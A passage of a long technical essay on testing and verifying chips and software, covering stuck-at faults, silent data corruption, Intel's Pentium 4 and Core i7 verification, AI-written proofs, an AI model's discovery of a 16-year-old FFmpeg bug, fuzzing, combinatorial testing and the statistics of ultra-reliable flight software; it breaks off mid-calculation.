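According to McCluskey, engineers first tested circuits by checking that they performed their functions, with little success. He dates the change to a 1958 talk by R. Eldred, who argued that tests should target a computer's components rather than the instructions it carries out. Testing components requires a list of the ways they can fail. The most widely used list is the single stuck-at fault model, which assumes that exactly one wire is stuck at 0 or 1 and that everything else works. A circuit with n wires has only 2n such faults.

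To detect a wire stuck at 0 or 1, a test pattern must drive the wire to the opposite value and let the error reach an output. Suppose a circuit computes (a AND b) OR c, and the wire between the two gates is stuck at 0. Only a = b = 1 puts a 1 on that wire when it works. Input c must be 0, because otherwise the output is 1 whether or not the wire works. The pattern 1, 1, 0 therefore exposes the fault. It also exposes a, b or the output stuck at 0. Because one pattern can expose several faults, engineers need far fewer patterns than there are faults. For McCluskey's ten-input circuit, eight well-chosen patterns detect any single stuck wire, while an exhaustive test takes 1,024.

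Software searches for these patterns. The search can take impractically long for some faults, and for others no pattern exists because the wire does not affect the output.

Scan chains let a tester set and read a chip's stored state, so each memory cell works like an extra input and output. In test mode, they link the memory cells into one long line, and the tester shifts in any chosen state, one bit per clock tick. The chip then runs normally for one tick, and the tester shifts the new state out while shifting the next test state in.

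Testing the chip with 25 input pins and 50 memory cells exhaustively would take 2^75 tests, or 1.2 million years at a billion tests a second. If the chip has 1,000 wires, it has 2,000 possible stuck-at faults, and checking for them takes at most 2,000 patterns of about 51 clock ticks each. That is roughly 100,000 ticks, or a thousandth of a second at 100 million ticks a second. An extra memory cell adds a few faults to the list and one tick to each pattern, whereas it would double the number of exhaustive tests.

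McCluskey gives a formula for the share of chips that pass the tests but are defective: 1 − Y^(1−T), where Y is the share of manufactured chips without defects and T is the share of stuck-at faults that the tests detect. If 90% of chips have no defects, the tests must detect about 99.9% of the faults to leave fewer than 100 defective chips per million. If the tests detect every stuck-at fault, the formula predicts no defective chips, which would be right only if every defect behaved like a stuck wire.

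### Defective chips in data centres

Google's experience is very different from that prediction. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have defects that the manufacturer's tests missed, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program gives a wrong answer with no sign of an error. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms and has not clearly improved in newer ones. Meta (2025) also reports about one faulty device per thousand.

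A typical bad processor in Google's tests gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. A fleet of a million chips would contain about a thousand such processors, which together would produce nearly one wrong output an hour.

Mitra and colleagues call the stuck-at model grossly inaccurate. They cite an estimate that, for one class of defects, over 90% of detections cannot be explained by the fault list. The test patterns caught those chips by luck, disturbing the damaged spot in some other way. Some chips fail only at particular voltages, temperatures or speeds, and manufacturers cannot afford to repeat a full set of tests at every combination. Other chips weaken after they leave the factory. When Google sent selected defective chips back to their makers, 29% failed tests that they had previously passed. The makers could not reproduce any fault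 in another 36%.

*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) shows why such faults are hard to reproduce. On a defective chip, the same instruction with the same inputs can sometimes give a right answer and sometimes a wrong one, depending on what else the chip is doing. The paper demonstrates this in a simulated processor by holding the wire that signals that an instruction's first operand is ready at a constant value. The test program loaded two numbers from memory and multiplied them twice. The first multiplication started before its operand had arrived and used a zero instead. The second gave the right answer because the operand had arrived by then.

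A defective multiplier could therefore pass even a test of every possible pair of numbers, if the defect happened not to appear during the test. Vavelidou and colleagues used this inconsistency to build a tool that rewrites ordinary programs so that instructions run twice and the program compares the results. They tried it on more than 3,000 Google servers that were known or suspected to be defective. It exposed 100 of them, and its checks caught 39% more than the checks already in the same programs. Only one of the servers they analysed failed when tested with a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. The method cannot catch a chip that makes the same mistake both times.

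Training a large AI model uses thousands of graphics processors for months, so it is likely to run into defective ones. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 23 defective processors from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. In one incident, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved point. The model's error suddenly jumped in the first two runs. The next two were normal, and then the jumps returned at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a jump at the same step each time. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective processors, so ByteDance now has two groups of machines repeat the same training step and looks for the first point where their results differ.

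Only a quarter of ByteDance's confirmed cases were found before the processors went into service, and 40% appeared about a year later. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear from heavy use, whereas Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, some of which appear only with time. ByteDance's sample is small, and the company may use its processors more heavily than most. Either way, factory testing is not enough, and operators have to keep checking chips that are already in use. On one Google platform, a few days of testing before the machines went into service found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Later tests found 29%, crash records and similar clues 49%, and checks inside users' software the remaining 10%.

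### Simulating the Pentium 4

*Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) describes how Intel searched for design faults in a chip before manufacturing it. The chip had 42 million transistors, and its design took more than a million lines of code.

Intel's computers simulated the whole chip at 3 to 5 clock cycles a second, even slower than the tens of cycles a second that Intel had managed for the original Pentium. Several thousand computers ran simulations around the clock. By the time the design went to the factory, they had simulated 2.384 × 10^11 cycles, counting both the whole chip and parts of it. A real chip running at 1 GHz gets through that many in about four minutes. (Bentley's paper says two minutes, but the division gives 238 seconds.)

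Intel nevertheless found 7,855 bugs before manufacture, because its engineers chose carefully what to simulate. They divided the chip into six clusters of related units and surrounded each with code that imitated its neighbours. A cluster ran much faster in simulation than the whole chip, and testers could put it into situations that were hard to produce from outside the chip. Engineers found 3,411 bugs by simulating clusters, another 2,398 by simulating the whole chip, and 1,554 by reading the code. They found the remaining 492 through formal verification and a few smaller methods.

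The engineers also measured coverage. A new suite of over 12,000 tests covered less than 10% of the paths through the chip's microcode (the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions). Because the simulated chip ran at three cycles a second, the test writers had avoided slow events such as page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in memory. Adding those events to the tests revealed several more bugs. When the design was finished, Intel was tracking almost 2.5 million conditions within units and more than 250,000 between them. Its tests had never triggered about 10% of the conditions within units and 25% of those between them.

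The Pentium 4 was also the first processor on which Intel used formal verification on a large scale during design. Engineers could not prove the whole chip correct, so they focused on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, where earlier checks had missed bugs. More than 10,000 proofs revealed just over 100 bugs. Bentley believed that Intel's other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them.

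One of these bugs was in multiplication. When a product has too many digits to store, the chip drops the last ones but keeps a "sticky bit", which records whether any of them was nonzero and is needed to round the result correctly. The bit was wrong for certain pairs of numbers. Random operands would trigger the fault about once in 5 × 10^20 multiplications, or once in 16,000 years at a billion multiplications a second. The Pentium's division bug was over 50 billion times more frequent. Bentley thought the multiplication bug could have passed every test on the finished chips too, and that Intel might then have faced another recall like the one in 1994.

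### Replacing tests with proof on the Core i7

Intel went further with a later processor, the Core i7, and replaced most of the testing of one cluster with proof. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues described the project in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (2009). Their main method was symbolic simulation, which O'Leary's *Chips with Confidence* (2016) illustrates using a circuit that adds two bits.

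An ordinary simulator needs four runs to check a circuit that adds two bits, one for each possible input. A symbolic simulator puts the names p and q on the input wires instead of 0s and 1s, and works out a formula for each output. The formula for the carry is "p and q", and the formula for the sum is "p or q, but not both". If these formulas are equivalent to the ones in the specification, the circuit is correct for all four inputs. For an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers, a single symbolic run with 160 names can replace 2^160 ordinary runs.

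However, the formulas may grow too large for the computer. One remedy is to mark a signal as unknown wherever its value should not matter. If the result is still correct, it is correct whether the signal is 0 or 1. Multiplication needs a different approach. O'Leary takes a circuit that computes A × B + C. The circuit splits B into digits, multiplies A by each digit and adds up the results. Symbolic simulation checks each stage separately. A second program, a theorem prover, then uses ordinary algebra to combine these facts and prove that the whole circuit returns A × B + C. The proof uses the circuit's internal structure to give the kind of assurance Dijkstra wanted for his multiplier.

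Control logic is harder to check, because its behaviour depends on stored state that may have built up over billions of clock ticks. A proof that allowed every conceivable state would fail on states that the chip never enters. Verifiers therefore look for an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when the chip starts up and stays true after each tick. For example, in a ring of eight memory cells, one cell holds a 1 and passes it to its neighbour at every tick. The statement "exactly one cell holds a 1" is true at the start, and if it is true before a tick, it is true afterwards. It is therefore always true, and nobody has to trace the ring tick by tick. Bryant's check of the Pentium divider used the same method, with the limit on the remainder as the invariant.

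The Core i7 invariant had about 800 parts, and people had to find them. It had so many largely because the chip saves power by stopping the clocks of idle units. Some facts that would be obvious if every clock kept running therefore need their own proofs.

The cluster carries out the chip's calculations and handles more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks a program's instructions. The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people at a time, about the size of a normal testing team or slightly larger. Intel still ran simple simulations early on and a moderate number of difficult cases, but dropped coverage-driven testing of this cluster entirely.

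Kaivola and colleagues explain that they didn't simply combine testing with proof because a partial proof saves hardly any testing. In coverage-driven testing, engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and run random inputs until they have hit most of them, hoping to also hit situations that nobody thought of. Testers still need to hit the listed situations that a proof already covers, because that is how they reach the unlisted ones. Proofs save much effort only if they cover everything that the tests would have covered.

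They missed five bugs. Full-chip simulation, which Intel kept, caught two of them. The other three were in the first manufactured chips, and Intel fixed them before the processor was ready for sale.

| Bug | Where it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip signals an event wrongly when it stores negative infinity by a certain route | Manufactured chips | The specification left this case open |
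| Two threads send out a setting at the same moment, and both end up with the same value | Manufactured chips | The proof for this logic was unfinished |
| Some invalid memory accesses produce the wrong type of error | Manufactured chips | The cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
| A flag for inexact results comes on when it should stay off | Full-chip simulation | The design and the specification both came from an older project and lacked the same change |
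| Reading a stored constant spoils the flags of the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | The proof for this logic was unfinished |

None of the five bugs was a failure of the proof method itself. Two escaped because their proofs were unfinished, as the team was still working out how to verify control logic while the design moved ahead. The other three are more worrying because they would have passed a finished proof. The cluster with the wrong protocol did exactly what its specification required, and the error was visible only to someone looking at both clusters together. The flag bug resembles the error in the Pentium's table, where a check based on the designers' own formula would have repeated their mistake. Kaivola and colleagues thought that an automatic comparison with the separate model used for simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three.

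Assumptions about neighbouring clusters carried a similar risk. The team turned each assumption used in the proofs into a small checking program that ran during full-chip simulation and reported any violation. This exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict.

No other cluster had so few bugs in the first manufactured chips. This result is encouraging, but arithmetic is unusually well suited to proof. O'Leary notes that engineers can write clear specifications for arithmetic, while for most other functions the designers' intentions exist only as English text, tables and diagrams. On the Pentium 4, the memory cluster had been the largest source of hardware bugs, with about a quarter of the total. A good record in arithmetic doesn't show that proof could have replaced testing for the memory cluster.

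Proof also takes less work when earlier proofs can be reused. By 2016 Intel was using proof to check the arithmetic of virtually all its processors and graphics chips, and it had adapted many of the proofs from those for the Pentium 4. When Bentley's colleagues reran their proofs on the first chip derived from the Pentium 4, they immediately found a complex floating-point bug.

### First-silicon success in 2026

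The industry as a whole is not getting better at getting chip designs right the first time. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, carried out with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 320 people working on custom chips and 284 working on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Only 5% of the custom-chip respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Most projects were behind schedule, and verification took about half of project time.

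The survey does not establish why the decline occurred. Logic errors remain a major reason for making a new version of a chip, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing, safety and security. A particularly large share of respondents worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex designs. Siemens EDA recruited participants in the same way in 2024 and 2026, so the figures for those years are comparable. It used a different recruitment method from 2007 to 2022, so the longer decline is less certain.

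A chip's first version can also fail without any defect reaching customers. The Core i7 counts as such a failure because Intel had to correct it before production, but customers never received the three bugs. The survey's FPGA results are more relevant to users because they include bugs that reached production, and the share of projects with such bugs rose.

### Proofs written by AI

The need for skilled labour on this scale, twenty person-years for one cluster, has also kept most software from being proved correct. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that the main obstacle was the need to write proofs by hand, not the theory. Its method gives an ordinary AI coding agent a whole theorem and lets it write the proof using any approach. A separate program, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects the result. Nobody has to trust the agent or read the proof,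 so an agent that often makes mistakes can still produce reliable proofs.

In the most ambitious example so far, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*) used agents to verify the kernel (the central part) of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and runs on several processor cores at once, so its steps can interleave in a vast number of orders. The proof covers every order, as well as power failures at any moment. It is about 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

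People still did much of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They also had to decide what to prove. Their main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system may print nothing except "hello world" and certain error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it prints something. The theorem does not rule out one program spying on another's data.

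It also assumes that the processor behaves as its formal model describes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in that model, the official one for the RISC-V family of processors. Even a correct model only describes a chip that works, and roughly one in a thousand chips in the data centres silently gives wrong answers.

Agents are also making specifications cheaper and faster to write. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a tool that adds formal specifications to C programs at an average cost of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program. The paper cites a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying a program that reads security certificates. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average over test programs and the second is for a complete piece of working software. *Specula* (2026) describes a similar effort for larger systems, in which agents write the specification and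 a tool searches it for errors, with no human involved.

These tools make specifications easier to write, but someone still has to check that the specification is right. If an agent derives a specification from existing code, it may copy the code's mistakes, and the proof will then succeed despite them. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote a large collection of security software together with proofs of its correctness. The specification for part of FrodoKEM, an encryption method, did not match the published standard, and the proof missed a defect. Standard test cases, trials with other software and human review caught the errors that the proofs had missed. *The Prover Is the Judge* concludes that the hard part is now specifying software correctly, and proposes that standards bodies publish standards in a form that proof tools can read.

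## The FFmpeg video decoder bug that testing missed for 16 years

Most software has not been proved correct. Its developers run a small fraction of the possible tests, so the faults they find depend on which tests they choose. FFmpeg, a free library for encoding and decoding video, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, because nearly every large video service relies on it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a fault in FFmpeg that testers and reviewers had missed for 16 years.

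### A number with two meanings

The fault was in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a widely used video format. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) traced it to a table that the decoder keeps for each frame. H.264 divides a frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and groups the blocks into one or more slices. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes has to check whether a neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. The table therefore stores the slice number for every block position.

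Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding, the program fills the table with 65,535, meaning "no slice owns this position yet". But the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit, so a slice can also have the number 65,535.

Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so slice numbers never reach 65,535, the value that marks a position with no block. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice has that number. Suppose a block in that slice lies at the left edge of the picture. The decoder looks up the position to its left and finds 65,535. This matches the number of the current slice, so the decoder treats the missing neighbour as real, writes outside the memory reserved for the picture, and crashes.

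FFmpeg's developers began using 65,535 as a marker in 2003, when they added the H.264 decoder. A 2010 rewrite turned the mistake into a security vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the vulnerability critical, and the developers have since fixed it.

Nobody would produce such a frame by accident. If each slice contains at least one block and no slices overlap, the frame needs at least 65,536 blocks, or 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, which is about twice the area of a 4K television picture. At that size, every block would have to be in its own slice.

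### Five million runs of the faulty line

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its programme for securing important software, reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. If the line is the one that compares slice numbers and it runs once per block, a single 4K frame runs it 32,400 times, so five million runs would be equivalent to only about five seconds of video.

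More runs of the same kind would not have helped. The comparison works for slice numbers 0 to 65,534 and can fail at 65,535. If no test video has more than 20 slices per frame, the tests cover only 20 of those 65,536 numbers, however often they run the line.

Branch coverage would not have exposed the fault either. It requires tests to exercise both outcomes of each decision, and ordinary video with a few slices does this because some neighbours belong to the same slice and others do not. A report could therefore show 100% line and branch coverage for this part of the decoder even though the slice counter had no limit.

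### Input partitions and boundary values

Testers who think about values usually start by sorting them into classes, as Kelly did with his list of times. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) calls these equivalence classes. For slices, a tester might choose the classes "one slice", "several slices" and "one slice per block". A frame with 50 slices would then represent every frame with several slices, including the one that crashes the decoder.

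Boundary-value testing adds the values at the edges of each class and just beyond them, because programmers often make mistakes there, such as writing "less than" instead of "at most". Zero is a common edge. Kuhn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) describes a find-and-replace function that failed when the search text and its replacement were both a single character long, a bug that tests using only typical words would have missed.

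A single test file with a well-chosen boundary value could have exposed the FFmpeg fault, but choosing that value required knowledge of the code. A tester who knew only how H.264 video works would have had little reason to treat 65,535 as a boundary, because that number comes from how FFmpeg's programmers chose to store the table. A tester who had read the code and noticed that it stored values from an unlimited counter in a 16-bit table could have tried frames with 65,535, 65,536 and 65,537 slices. The first would have passed, and the second could have crashed the decoder.

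### What fuzzers reward

With fuzzing, testers don't have to choose values by hand. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and checks for crashes. The most successful kind uses coverage as a guide. It starts with a few valid files, changes some bytes at random, runs the decoder on the result and records which branches ran. If a changed file reaches a branch that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further.

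This lets the fuzzer make progress in small steps. Suppose a decoder accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte marker. A random file has one chance in 4.3 billion of starting with it. But if the decoder checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, and the fuzzer can find each one in about 256 tries, or roughly a thousand tries in all.

A fuzzer also needs a test oracle, but the one it has is usually crude and cannot check whether the decoded picture is right. Testers therefore build the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. This catches a serious class of faults without any specification of what the video should look like.

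In an early report, Google said that OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software, ran ten trillion test inputs a day across 47 projects and had already found 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg. The service now covers more than 1,300 projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, which also reports serious vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years.

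Coverage guidance works when inputs that come closer to the fault also reach new code. But a frame with 2,000 slices brings the slice counter closer to the fault than one with 1,000 while running the same branches, so coverage gives the fuzzer no reason to keep it. Some fuzzers also record roughly how often each branch runs, but AFL, a widely used one, treats all counts of 128 or more alike. Fuzzers also favour small files because they run faster, and 65,536 slices take up more than 300,000 bytes even at five bytes per slice.

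Fuzzing did expose a similar mistake in FFmpeg's decoder for another video format, FFV1. In *avcodec/ffv1dec*, Niedermayer added a missing limit on the number of slices and credited OSS-Fuzz with finding the mistake. An FFV1 file gives the number of slices in a header, so one small random change there can push the number past the limit. The H.264 decoder counts slices as they arrive, so a fuzzer would have to supply all 65,536 of them to trigger the bug.

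### Thirty-four switches and 33 tests

Many failures depend on a combination of values, such as a pressure below 10 and a volume above 300. Testing every combination of all the variables is usually impossible, but covering every combination of a few variables at a time can take surprisingly few tests. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two variables, or any three or another chosen number, appears at least once.

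Three on-off switches have eight possible settings. If 0 means off and 1 means on, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover all pairs, meaning that any two switches go through all four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. These tests would expose any fault that depends on only one or two switches, but would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

The savings grow with the number of switches. Kuhn, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a device with 34 on/off switches, which has 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible settings. There are 34 × 33 × 32 / 6 = 5,984 ways to pick three switches, and each trio has eight settings, which makes 47,872 combinations to cover. Every test sets all 34 switches, so it covers one combination for each of the 5,984 trios. Eight tests would be enough if they never repeated a combination. Some repetition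 is unavoidable, and Kuhn covers them all with 33 tests.

| Switches that may interact | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 3 | 47,872 | 33 |
| Any 4 | 742,016 | 85 |
| Any 6 | 86,073,856 | 522 |
| All 34 | 17,179,869,184 | 17,179,869,184 |

Adding on-off variables requires few extra tests. NIST's *Semiconductor Design Verification Technical Plan* reports that 71 tests can cover every three-way combination of settings among 1,000 such variables. Allowing each variable more values requires many more tests. For 20 variables with ten values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering every four-way combination takes about 20,000 tests, still far fewer than the 10^20 needed to cover every combination of all 20.

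Whether 33 tests are enough depends on how many factors real failures involve. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large data system under development at NASA and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed only one or two factors, and none needed more than six. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that in the NASA system one factor was enough for 67% of the failures, two for 93% and three for 98%. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, updated in 2025, states that nobody has since found a failure involving more than six factors.

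However, these data cover only failures that somebody noticed and explained. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls came with enough detail to count the factors. A failure that needed ten conditions at once would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it would be less likely to enter the data.

Direct trials also support the method. NIST had 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering all combinations of the values its testers had selected. An array of 1,818 tests that covered every group of four variables found all the failures that the full set did. Arrays that covered only pairs or groups of three missed some. In another trial, students tested subway control software with 296 tests from covering arrays and found 22 bugs. The company's own 438 tests had found seven, one of which the students missed.

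The FFmpeg fault fits the pattern, since it depends almost entirely on one factor, the number of slices. Yet a covering array would probably have missed it. The tester must first choose a few values for each variable, and the array combines only those values. A single test may be enough if 65,536 slices is one of them, but otherwise even an array that covers every group of six variables will miss the fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that the tests come close to an exhaustive run only if each variable has a small set of distinct values. They also exclude software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events, such as the calls that filled up Kaner's telephone.

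### How the model found the fault

Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview FFmpeg's source code, a working copy of the program and a short request to find a security vulnerability. The computer had no internet connection. In searches of this kind, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes data from strangers might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then work on different files, starting with the highest rated.

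Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. It then runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding diagnostic output where that helps, and revises or drops the hypothesis if the program behaves correctly. It either reports that it found nothing or describes the bug and supplies an input that triggers it. Another copy then judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pass on.

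To find this fault by reading the code, one needs to connect three facts: the table has 16-bit entries, the program fills it with 65,535, and nothing limits the counter. Simple arithmetic then gives the slice number that triggers the fault, and a single frame can confirm it. Here a machine applied Dijkstra's advice to use a mechanism's internal structure, though without the proof he wanted.

The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000, or a few tens of dollars per run. It also found other vulnerabilities, including some in the decoders for the newer H.265 and AV1 formats. The cost of the one successful run would understate the cost of finding the slice bug, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed, as Carlini and colleagues note about a similar search.

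People had been free to read the same code since 2003. A model can read it repeatedly, file by file, at a price few projects could match with expert reviewers. Starting such a search also takes less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a critical flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress in six hours, with two free AI models and no coding experience.

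### Five confirmed findings at curl

Not every maintainer was as impressed. curl is a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions and has more than twenty billion installations. In May 2026 its lead developer received a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" from a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* recounts that the project's security team studied them for several hours and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

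The scan also listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. curl had fewer bugs left to find than most programs, because earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Still, the developer saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools and attributed most of the excitement to marketing.

Part of the difference from FFmpeg is how candidate bugs were confirmed. In the FFmpeg search, AddressSanitizer had to detect a memory error, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive. The curl scan checked its candidates by rereading the source code. Rereading can show what a function does with an unusual argument, but whether that behavior is a fault depends on what curl's developers promised its users.

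A later case supports this explanation. In the autumn of 2026, the maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing programs, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, with crash logs and steps to reproduce each failure. He writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he could test every report and spotted no false positives.

Mythos's wider record is harder to judge. By late May 2026, it had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% to be real. The reviewed cases were probably not a random sample, so the rate for the other 21,119 could be much lower. Mythos also tended to overstate severity. Of 27 published vulnerabilities, it had rated 13 too high and one too low. Severity often depends on how people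 install a program and who has access to it, which is hard to tell from the source code.

### When a search finds nothing

The curl scan found no memory errors like the one in FFmpeg, which is mildly encouraging but does not show that curl has none. Unlike random tests drawn from the operational profile, a model's search does not give an estimate of the failure rate, because nobody knows what share of the remaining faults it would have found. Even a hundred searches that find nothing may all have missed the same faults.

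Repeated searches have kept finding more bugs. The radare2 maintainer had already fixed every bug from an earlier AI search, which used an OpenAI tool, before the 372 reports arrived. In June 2026, two months after the slice bug became public, a security start-up's AI agent reported 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, according to the Serbian news item *AI otkrio više od 20 zero-day ranjivosti starih dve decenije* (2026). While still drafting the article about the scan, curl's lead developer received new reports of suspected flaws.

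## Flight-control software and the one-in-a-billion failure target

Testing software on random samples of real use can give its failure rate, which a search for bugs cannot, but some software must fail extremely rarely. Aviation regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Software that controls the aircraft directly has to meet the same target. In 1993 two NASA researchers showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm that software meets it. Airliners still fly with such software because regulators accept a different kind of evidence.

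### The rule for tests without a failure

Take a program that fails with probability p on an input drawn at random from real use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and N independent tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is very nearly e^(−Np) when p is small. A tester who wants a program this bad to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time must choose N so that e^(−Np) is at most 0.05. For any confidence level C, the required number of tests without a failure is

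N = −ln(1 − C)/p

The number of failure-free tests needed to show that a program's failure probability is below p is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses. The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so 3,000 tests are enough even for a program with 2^128 possible inputs. The same rule applies to miles driven by a self-driving car or prompts given to a language model.

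The rule works well for modest targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the rule's use on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests, and engineers ran a test of that size after the software was licensed. The experts who assessed it for the licence had weaker evidence, because the earlier tests did not represent real demands. They accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the one in 10,000 originally required, and a re-examination of the plant's safety case found that this was enough.

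However, the formula is valid only if the inputs in future use follow exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the tests, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) warn in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Some critical programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. Operating records will rarely include that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the program will fail on those occasions, however good its record.

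Software can also depend on an input that nobody knew about. The developers of another program assured its assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Independence between tests is hard to establish when a program has stored state, because what it does at any moment can depend on everything since it was switched on. A single test therefore lasts from start-up to shutdown. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a customer who offers 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system as evidence that it is safe for a critical task. That is several times what the formula seems to require, but the records may contain far fewer tests than hours, and hardly any of those tests will recur exactly in the new task. The formula better suits a reactor shutdown system, which can return to the same initial state after every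 demand.

The tester also needs a reliable oracle, because the formula counts every unnoticed failure as a success. And the program must not change. If it fails and someone repairs it, Littlewood cautiously advises treating the repaired version as a new program and counting only the failure-free tests since the repair.

### Butler and Finelli's 114 years

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a probability of 10^-9 of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10^10 hours between failures on average. Running many copies side by side shortens the test, but not by enough:

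| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

If a system fails at the target rate of 10^-9 per flight hour, testers would expect one failure in a billion hours. To show at 95% confidence that the system meets the target, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies running continuously about 34 years. Butler and Finelli's target is ten times stricter.

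Testing would take less time if the software could handle inputs faster in the laboratory than in the air. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to test each one, could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second and uses most of its computer's capacity to handle them, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far longer tests. But they point out that any claim then depends on whether the simulation, and the oracle that judges the outputs, are right. A billion simulated hours will not remove a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator leaves out something important.

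### Reliability growth and the 23rd bug

Developers usually fix the bugs that testing reveals, so the failure rate falls as testing continues. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling rate and extrapolates it, which seems to offer a way to predict a very low rate without measuring it.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 for the first bug to 0.00077 for the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the six rates:

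ln(rate of bug n) = 0.2358 − 1.415n

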